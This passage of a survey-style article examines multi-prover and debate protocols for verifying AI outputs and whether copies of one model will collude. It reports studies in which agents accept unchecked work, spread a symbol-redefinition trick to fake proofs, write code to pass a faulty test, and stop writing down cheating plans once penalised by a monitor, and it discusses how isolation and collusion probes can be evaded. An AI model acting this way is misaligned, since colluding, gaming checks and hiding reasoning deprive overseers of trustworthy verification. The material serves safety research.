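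*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) uses a memoryless prover of this kind in a practical protocol. The provers are ordinary programs that claim a formula has no satisfying assignment. The usual proof derives new clauses from old ones until it reaches a contradiction, and it can be exponentially longer than the formula. The verifier queries the provers about the proof instead of reading it. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the verifier needed several orders of magnitude less time than a conventional checker, while the provers' overhead was about 150 times the work of finding the proof.

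Czerner and colleagues also warn that a verifier cannot check whether a prover is memoryless or whether two provers are independent. They conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide safety but not security, meaning that the protocols can guard against faults but not against an adversary who is free to break the rules.

This warning applies most strongly to a verifier that sees only the answers. Someone who runs the network on their own computers decides what text each run receives and can delete everything the run leaves behind. Isolation then depends on the software around the network, which an engineer can inspect. A customer who uses the network through another company's service has to trust that company. Placing the runs too far apart to exchange signals before they answer would remove the need for trust, but large networks answer so slowly that the distances required would be impractical.

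### How isolation fails

A network that only turns one text into another cannot contact its copies. AI agents are less contained because developers connect the network to tools for searching, storing files and running programs. The table lists ways information about one copy's questioning can reach another.

| Channel | What a copy may learn | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that lasts between sessions | Questions and answers from the other copy's session | Start every run from the same saved state and delete what it stores |
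| Shared tools, such as a database or a folder | Anything the other copy writes, including the names of its files | Give each copy separate tools |
| Network access | Anything the other copy sends or publishes | Block access until both copies have answered |
| Messages from the verifier | Text from the other copy, or a hint in the choice of question | Choose all the questions for a round before reading any answer |
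| Timing | How long the other copy took to answer | Send questions and collect answers at fixed times |

The verifier's own messages can leak one prover's answer to the other, which is easy to overlook. A natural follow-up question to B would be "The other expert says x is false. Is that right?" This defeats the eight-clause test, because B only has to agree.

Hammond and Adam-Day print a debate transcript in which the verifier does something similar, beginning a question to one prover with "Given the explanation about sorting from Expert_2". This is acceptable in debate, where the provers may hear everything, but in a two-prover proof the same kind of question would create a channel between provers who have no other contact.

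Even a short message between provers can greatly weaken a soundness guarantee. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, with each token. Since every leaked bit can double the soundness error, each leaked token multiplies the bound on that error by 100,000. Suppose a protocol has a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The bound rises to one in 11 million after one leaked token and one in 110 after two. After three, it exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

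With three tokens, the theorem no longer rules out the provers passing, but three tokens may not always be enough. They are enough for the test in which B has to repeat A's random 40-bit number.

If three tokens leak, the eight-clause test needs about 1,460 rounds instead of 652 to reach an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. In their experiment with computer programs, Hammond and Adam-Day limit messages to 150 words, which is roughly 200 tokens, or up to 3,300 bits. Making up for one forwarded answer of that length would take about 54,000 extra rounds. Ordinary English carries much less information than this, but the soundness guarantee has to hold even if the provers have agreed on a code.

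METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation rather than acting as provers, but the finding shows that agents can communicate even when their developer intends to isolate them.

### Two provers in a trained system

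A verifier with a fixed procedure needs a precisely stated claim. Hammond and Adam-Day wanted to check claims that have no such statement, so they trained the verifier as well as the provers. In their two-prover protocol, each prover has a private channel to the verifier. Training adjusts each network to reduce its loss. Let c be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and s its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. The losses are then

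verifier: c + s, each prover: c − s.

The verifier's objective is to keep both errors, c and s, small. The provers' objective is to make it accept everything, so they benefit from a lower c and a higher s.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, then a verifier and two provers form a valid two-prover proof exactly when they are in an approximate equilibrium of this game. The verifier chooses its strategy first and the provers choose the best joint reply, which may use a shared random signal. Since the provers have the same loss, the proof can treat them as a single player that sends messages through two separate channels, which is also a good description of copies of a network with shared weights.

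The definition of the approximate equilibrium is loose enough to include any system with c + s below 1. A verifier that accepts every true claim would qualify even if the provers could fool it 99% of the time on the worst false claim. Such a verifier is still useful if it can repeat the protocol with fresh questions and isolated provers, since 459 rounds would bring its error below 1%.

The theorem describes the goal of training but does not guarantee that training will reach it. In slides for a 2025 conference, Hammond and Adam-Day say that these equilibria are challenging to reach and that training algorithms still need much improvement. Learning algorithms usually reduce the average error, whereas c and s refer to the worst case. The verifier must also anticipate how the provers will respond to any strategy it adopts, rather than only react to their current behaviour.

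Their first experiment used about 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices each. The provers claimed that the two graphs were the same apart from their labels, and the verifier's network was too shallow to decide this reliably alone. With one prover, the verifier learned to classify the valid pairs almost perfectly. A simple method is to pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. The two-prover protocol brought no improvement. A verifier with two provers could have used the same method and ignored one of them, so the failure came from the training rather than from a limit of the protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the method is harder to learn with several provers.

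The second experiment was closer to practical use. It started from 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had inserted a subtle bug. Half of these bugs took at most seven single-character edits. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same year, served as the provers, and GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier. The provers had to argue for a program whether or not it was correct. In each of eight training rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned the models on the conversations in which they had earned a reward.

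The two-prover protocol improved accuracy on new problems by about 11% over a verifier trained without provers. The one-prover protocol did about as well, so the experiment gives little reason to credit the gain to separation. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the trained networks ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. The protocols differed more on this measure, and the two-prover protocol had the smallest share of such programs.

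This is meant to measure worst-case performance, but it favours inconsistent verifiers. A verifier that tossed a coin would be wrong ten times out of ten on only one program in 1,024. One that was wrong 70% of the time on a program would still have a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten, and the program would then not be counted. After training, the verifier without provers tended to be either always right or always wrong about a program, while verdicts in the two-prover protocol varied more. Some of the two-prover protocol's apparent advantage may therefore come from this variation.

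The training method also affected the comparison. The usual method kept only conversations in which the verifier was right, which made a verifier that already rejected too often reject even more. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one in 80% of conversations at first, gradually reducing the share to zero. This made the verifier without provers much more accurate, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. Under every protocol, the verifier was always wrong on fewer programs, and debate did particularly well.

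It is also unclear how far these results apply to copies. In the appendix, Hammond and Adam-Day say that both provers are fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, but not whether they have the same weights. They also did not vary how isolated the provers were, for instance by letting them talk in some runs. In the transcript they print from after training, the verifier never asks both provers the same question. It asks one how the program evaluates a fraction and the other whether the order of operations is right. The answers overlap, but the verifier has no exact check like comparing A's value for x with B's.

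### Why a trained verifier has no worst-case guarantee

The bound of 23/24 in the eight-clause test covers all 134 million joint plans, including those nobody has tried. Designers can train and test a neural verifier on only some provers and inputs. If it rejects all 1,000 buggy programs in a test, they can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 0.3% of buggy programs from the same source, defended by the same provers. But a new prover may argue differently or choose a different program. If one defense of one buggy program always fools the verifier, the soundness error is 1, even if the average error rate is low.

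Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which good average performance on a large sample carries over to the worst case. In their example, a small change to the input changes every available strategy's error rate only slightly, so for every possible input, a large sample contains one that is similar enough.

Programs do not satisfy this condition in any useful way. A verifier that accepts everything has an error rate of 0 on a correct program and 1 on the same program after seven edits insert a bug. For this argument to estimate the true worst-case error rate to within 0.1, every possible program would have to be less than half an edit from one in the sample, so the sample would have to contain them all.

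Another approach is to train an adversary to search for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that an ideal adversary leads to the same equilibria as the worst-case losses. A trained adversary, however, finds only the weaknesses its training leads it to, so the designers still have no guarantee about the worst case.

Hammond and Adam-Day consider their methods far from ready to enforce safety in complex applications. They also warn that the training rewards a powerful network for misleading a weaker one, a skill it could also use to manipulate people.

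### Work since 2025

The experiment with GPT-4o belongs to an earlier generation of models, and most of the later work has a single prover or a different aim. (A model list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes later provers from the project, based on a model with 32 billion parameters, but gives no results.)

*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses general-purpose language models as prover and verifier without further training. Their exchange is meant to show when a system should answer and when it should abstain. The paper borrows the structure of interactive proofs but states that their formal guarantees do not transfer.

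Training a prover to be easy to check can also make it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose dividing the work between two networks. The first learns only to solve problems, and the second turns its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. This addresses the loss of accuracy in honest provers, but it doesn't bound how often dishonest ones can fool the verifier.

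A fixed, hand-written verifier can have such a bound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one example, *Self-Proving Models*, in which a trained model has to convince a fixed verifier that each of its answers is correct. Soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is only averaged over typical inputs. This division is sensible because when the model fails to prove a correct answer, the user loses that answer but does not accept a false one.

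In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often honest models fail, using ten recent language models. Their benchmark has 100 tasks. In each task, the claim is true and a single model has to prove it to a fixed verifier. The verifier would accept a false claim with probability at most 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million. In the graph test with shuffled labels, for example, a prover that can only guess has this chance of being right 23 times in a row.

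| Model | All 100 tasks | 40 tasks with several rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3 | 9.3 |

The figures are average numbers of successful proofs over three runs. On the tasks with several rounds, Sol made mistakes in following the protocol or using tools in 17.5% of its attempts, and Terra did in 45%. Sol found the right method but still failed in eight cases, and Terra did in seven. A rejection by a fixed verifier is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, even when the prover is a strong model.

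None of these projects puts two isolated neural networks in front of a fixed verifier. Czerner and colleagues use a fixed verifier, but their provers are conventional programs. Hammond and Adam-Day use neural networks as provers and train the verifier too. A practical difficulty in combining the two approaches is that each copy of the model would need its own set of tools, since Shu and colleagues found that models need tools to complete practical proof tasks.

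## Whether copies of one network will oppose each other

Debate and cross-examination work only if one prover tries to expose the other's errors, and isolating the provers from each other cannot guarantee that. Copies of one network may have less reason to expose each other's errors than two unrelated systems would.

### The case that collusion can be prevented

Some AI safety researchers assume that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably join forces against anyone who tried to set them against each other. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, considers this unfounded. He says he has never seen an explicit argument for it, and he lists conditions that make collusion harder. The table compares these conditions with those in a debate between two copies.

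| What makes collusion harder | Two copies in a debate |
|---|---|
| Many participants have to join | There are only two |
| One defector can ruin the plan | Either copy can expose the falsehood |
| Participants have different histories and aims | The weights are identical, and only the assigned sides differ |
| Participants can exchange little information | Each hears everything the other says |
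| Each decision stands alone | This holds if every debate starts from a fresh run |
| Participants know little about one another's situation | Each copy can work out how the other reasons |

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of capable systems resist collusion, so an arrangement that fails, such as a pair of copies, does not refute him. He accepts that copies may give matching deceptive answers, and that for some purposes a designer should treat them as a single source of information. But he thinks some precautions work even on copies. Limits on communication stop them from coordinating on anything they learn after they separate. An examiner can also restart a copy many times from the same saved state and ask it different questions, which makes lying risky. For roles such as proposer and critic, he would use different systems.

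His critics doubt that these obstacles are enough. If twenty systems far more capable than people would all gain by cooperating, they have a strong reason to look for a way, and they may find one that the designers missed. They might even cooperate without exchanging messages, if each system predicts how the others will decide and cooperates when it expects enough of them to do the same. This objection is strongest for copies, because a copy can predict what another copy will do by looking at its own reasoning.

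### Linked choices

An invented game shows how much depends on this reasoning. Two copies debate before a judge who is about to accept a falsehood that both have noticed. Each can expose it or let it stand. If only one exposes it, that copy wins 1 and the other loses 1. If both make the same choice, the debate is a draw and each scores 0. The falsehood passes only if both let it stand, and each copy then also gains b.

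| | Twin exposes it | Twin lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Copy exposes it | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Copy lets it stand | −1, 1 | b, b |

Suppose a copy takes its twin's choice as given. If the twin exposes the falsehood, the copy scores 0 by exposing it too and −1 by staying silent. If the twin stays silent, the copy scores 1 by exposing the falsehood and b by staying silent. So the copy colludes only if b exceeds 1 and it expects its twin to collude too.

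Suppose the copy reasons that its twin runs the same computation on the same information and will therefore make the same choice. Then either both collude and get b each, or neither does and each gets 0, so the copy colludes whenever b is above 0.

When b is between 0 and 1, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should treat a twin's choice as linked to its own, but the outcome for the verifier depends on how trained networks actually reason.

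The link doesn't have to be perfect. If a copy believes that its twin will match its choice with probability q, whatever that choice is, it does better by colluding when

b > 2(1 − q)/q.

The threshold is about 0.22 when q is 90%, and about 0.02 when q is 99%.

Raising the stakes does not deter a copy that is certain its choice is linked to its twin's. If the winner gets 10 and the loser −10, such a copy colludes for any b above 0, because it expects a draw whether or not it colludes. A copy that takes its twin's choice as given colludes only if b exceeds 10. The verifier could instead give each copy a bonus r when both expose a falsehood, and linked copies would then collude only if b exceeded r. But the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the copies could get the bonus by planting falsehoods for each other to expose.

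If b is zero, the copies gain nothing from colluding. In a zero-sum debate, a positive b has to come from outside the game, because whatever one side wins the other loses. For instance, the network might have a goal of getting sabotaged research through review, whichever copy wins the debate. Designers can also create a positive b by accident if they reward both agents for approving each other's work.

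### Two agents that approve each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied such a reward in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe the experiment and repeat it with a model of their own choice. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember earlier ones. In each episode, each agent completes a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accepts or rejects its partner's work. The rules allow it to accept only after receiving its partner's complete work log.

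The log never arrives, because it usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the agents can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rules must reject every time. After the verdicts, both agents receive the same reward, which is ten points for each verdict that matched the actual quality of the work. Across ten models, agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

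The feedback leads agents to accept work without the log. In Luo and colleagues' version, the work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unseen earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting it earns 1.3. No agent accepts work without the log in the first episode. But agents that follow the rule are repeatedly told that their verdict was wrong, and they write private notes that loosen the rule. In the runs that Shi and colleagues released for the model Qwen3.6-27B, 98 of 100 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log.

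Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log, but this doesn't show that either agent accepts because the other does. They also paired an ordinary agent with one trained to follow the rule. The ordinary agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was another ordinary agent, a difference within the margin of error. Each agent therefore seems to learn this behavior separately, from the feedback, rather than by agreement with the other.

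The experiment provides little evidence about zero-sum play, because neither agent loses anything when its partner's work passes. In the terms of the invented game, the reward itself supplies b. The experiment does show that telling agents to check carefully is a weak defence when the feedback favours approval. Memory also matters, as Drexler's list suggests. Shi and colleagues found that restricting the agents' access to earlier episodes reduced collusion, but agents need that memory for long tasks.

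### Rivals that report each other

Researchers at Google DeepMind set up something closer to a contest in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, and the program Lean checked their proofs. The agents could write to one another and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Once a proof was accepted, that problem was closed to the other agents.

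After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to redefine mathematical symbols so that a hard statement became trivial. Its false proofs entered the library, where other agents learned the trick. The trick spread in about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to claim to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

| What the agents did | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9 |
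| Followed the rules at first, then used the trick | 5 |
| Reported the cheating or warned others | 24 |
| Never learned of it | 62 |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 opposed it. Agents with identical weights therefore behaved in opposite ways, depending on what each had seen and done. Most of the agents that raised no objection didn't know about the trick, so their silence is not evidence of collusion.

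Rivalry both exposed cheating and encouraged it. A false proof took a problem away from every other agent, which gave the losers a reason to investigate, and one of them discovered the trick after losing a difficult problem. But honest agents saw that they would keep losing to cheats, and some responded by cheating. The game was not strictly zero-sum, since an agent could gain without any particular rival losing. The agents that reported the cheating couldn't remove a proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was reading their complaints in real time. In a debate, by contrast, the judge acts on an objection before reaching a verdict.

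*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports controlled experiments on the spread of cheating, using 20,111 agents, most of them running on gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, so a correct program failed it, and the instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test. Honest agents could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault.

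When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents were more likely to repeat a teammate's cheat than their own. All 84 cheated when the record attributed the cheat to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when it attributed the same cheat to them.

A copy assigned to check the work behaved very differently. In one experiment, Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna as both the reviewer and the workers, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It could read the code, whereas the agents that Shi and colleagues studied had to judge work without receiving its log. So a copy can oppose another copy's cheating when it can see the evidence. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record copied it, although the reviewer had rejected it in nearly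 every case.

The effect of honest warnings also depended heavily on timing. In one comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning when the record showed the cheat without a label, while 82% cheated after the same warning when the record showed it as accepted.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. So whether copies of a network will resist bad examples depends partly on the network.

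None of these results shows whether an agent treats a copy of itself differently from another model. To test the argument about linked choices, an experimenter could tell some debaters that their opponent is a copy and others that it is a different model, and offer both groups the same reward if the verifier accepts a false claim.

### Errors that both copies share

An opponent may also stay silent because it doesn't see the error. Copies learned from the same training data, so a false belief that leads one to make a mistake may lead the other to overlook it. The judge then hears no objection, just as in collusion, although neither copy intends to deceive anyone.

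Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far the mistakes of two models overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

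Suppose a prover and its critic each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of questions. If κ is 0.5, they are both wrong on 5.5%. If κ is 1, they are both wrong on 10%, so the critic misses every error the prover makes, even though the critic is right 90% of the time.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models are lenient towards models that resemble them. Nine models judged answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since better models also tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

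In one example using models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Goel and colleagues and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both find that mistakes overlap more among more accurate models. *Correlated Errors* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and finds that this happens more often when they share a developer or base architecture. Copies share both, as well as their weights, so they are close to the worst case.

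When one copy fails to object to a flawed step in another's argument, it is hard to tell whether the silence is deliberate or the copy has a blind spot. An examiner could restart the silent copy from a saved state and ask directly whether the step is wrong. If the copy identifies the error, it probably held back during the debate. If it defends the step, it may have a blind spot or may still be colluding.

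### Using a different model as the opponent

The most obvious remedy is to have a different model argue against the prover. It may catch errors that a copy would miss, and its own choice is weaker evidence of what the prover will choose. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit in training. A strong model that learned from a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two differed more.

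Good opponents may be scarce, however. A critic has to be capable enough to find the flaw, and the most capable models tend to have the most similar blind spots. A weaker model might make different mistakes but be unable to follow the argument. Different models could also collude if each expected the other to, even though they would predict each other less well than copies would.

Replacing the copy has another disadvantage in debate with cross-examination, where the opponent has to predict the prover's answers. A model with different weights may be worse at this than a copy.

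### Training agents to object

Developers can also keep the same network and change its rewards. One option is a fine for approving bad work. Suppose an agent that accepts unseen work earns 1 if the work is good and −(1 + λ) if it is bad, while an agent that rejects it earns −1 or 1 respectively. If a fraction p of the work is good, Luo and colleagues show that accepting it unseen pays better unless λ is at least

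(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The fine must increase as the agents become more reliable, because an agent that never checks is then rarely wrong. It must be about 11 when 87% of the work is good, and 196 when 99% is.

Luo and colleagues therefore reward the evidence behind a verdict:

| Evidence received | Verdict | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | matches the quality of the work | 1 |
| Complete log | does not match it | −1 |
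| No complete log | reject | 0 |
| No complete log | accept | −1 |

Rejecting is always better without the log, however good the partner's work usually is, but when the log is available, a correct verdict earns more reward than refusing to check. Each agent was also rewarded for doing its own task well, because training it only as a reviewer made it worse at that task.

After 192 training runs of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% on new tasks. The agents still completed about as many of their own tasks correctly as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

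This training relies on a mechanical check of whether the log has arrived, but whether a debater has found the most serious flaw in an argument cannot be checked mechanically. Luo and colleagues also tested the agents only in the game used for training, although they changed the wording of the rule and the message limit. When the log could be sent, the trained agents still accepted without a complete, exact copy in 33% of their verdicts, but in many of these cases they had received a log that was nearly complete or differed only in formatting.

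Debate training gives the two sides opposite rewards. If one network plays both sides, its total reward in every debate is zero, whether or not it finds flaws in the arguments. Training can still improve it by treating each side separately and reinforcing the moves that won against the other side. This favours a debater that treats its opponent's choice as fixed, but it doesn't prove that the network will reason this way when the outcome affects a goal outside the debate.

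### What a safety argument based on debate assumes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate, using one system for both sides. The argument has four main claims:

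1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain much by changing its policy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction small while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim covers failure to compete. A debater that regularly ignores winning objections is giving up reward, so the system has not reached this equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain moves so that training never reinforces them. For instance, if the estimator never mentions a particular kind of flaw, it is never rewarded for doing so, and the training curve may look as if the system has nothing more to learn.

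Buhl and colleagues require evidence that the debaters are not missing out on large rewards. One suggestion is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they count this as evidence that the prover was not holding back. But the prover's reward would also stay the same if the estimator kept avoiding the same objections during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain reliable guarantees and call this a major gap in their argument.

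Collusion could also involve the judge. Human judgements are expensive, so the training uses a model that imitates them. That model might deliberately misreport what people would say to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but they doubt this will be enough for very capable judges.

The company would then run two copies, one that answers developers' questions and one that does research in an isolated data centre. Buhl and colleagues require a separate argument that the two copies cannot do more harm by coordinating covertly. They also assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, so their argument covers deliberate errors. Their argument works only where a few errors can do little damage.

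A version of the model checks each research paper from the data centre in several debates, and the paper must pass all of them before anyone uses it. Repeating the debate helps catch errors that a single debate misses by chance, but does nothing about a blind spot that the copies share or a falsehood that they always let pass.

### Detecting collusion from inside the network

When colluders say nothing suspicious, the verifier may still find evidence of collusion in their activations, the numbers a network computes internally while producing an answer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They often measure its success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen colluding case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

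*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, NARCBench, to test this method. The researchers trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly passed on card counts through their public behaviour. On each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 cases even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

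The probe scores each agent, and the monitor has to combine the scores without knowing which agents are colluding. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Rose and colleagues found that no way of combining the scores was best for every task. Two copies in a debate can form only one such group, so the monitor doesn't face this difficulty.

The probes transferred only partly to settings where nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues conclude that training on instructed collusion may not capture all the signs of spontaneous collusion. A monitor that reads transcripts would also have had little evidence in one such setting, where the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

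Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason. They added agents that were told to collude but refused. The published NARCBench probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than chance. A probe trained to make this distinction scored 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the network's input. The probes were mostly detecting what the agents had been told, including a note telling the refusers that they had declined.

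A decision to collude leaves some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each one choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a threshold with false alarms in 1% of honest cases, it caught 45% of attempts.

A probe that catches about 45% of collusion and wrongly flags about 1% of other debates would be hard to use if collusion were rare. If the copies colluded in 100 of 100,000 debates, the probe would catch about 45 of them and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

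Mohsin and Rahman had more success when they trained the goal of colluding into the weights, with no instruction in the text. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.995, even on messages written before any colluder had argued openly for the group's secret goal. They caution that the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training.

Probes also require access to the network's internal computations, which customers of a company's service may not have. Colluders may also adapt. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer agents after they learned it was monitoring them. Training a network to avoid alarms carries a similar risk. Vaid describes earlier work in which researchers penalised models whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down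 their plans.

Even a perfect collusion detector would miss errors that both copies fail to notice. A copy that hasn't noticed the other's error hasn't decided to hide it, so a probe of its activations would find no such decision.
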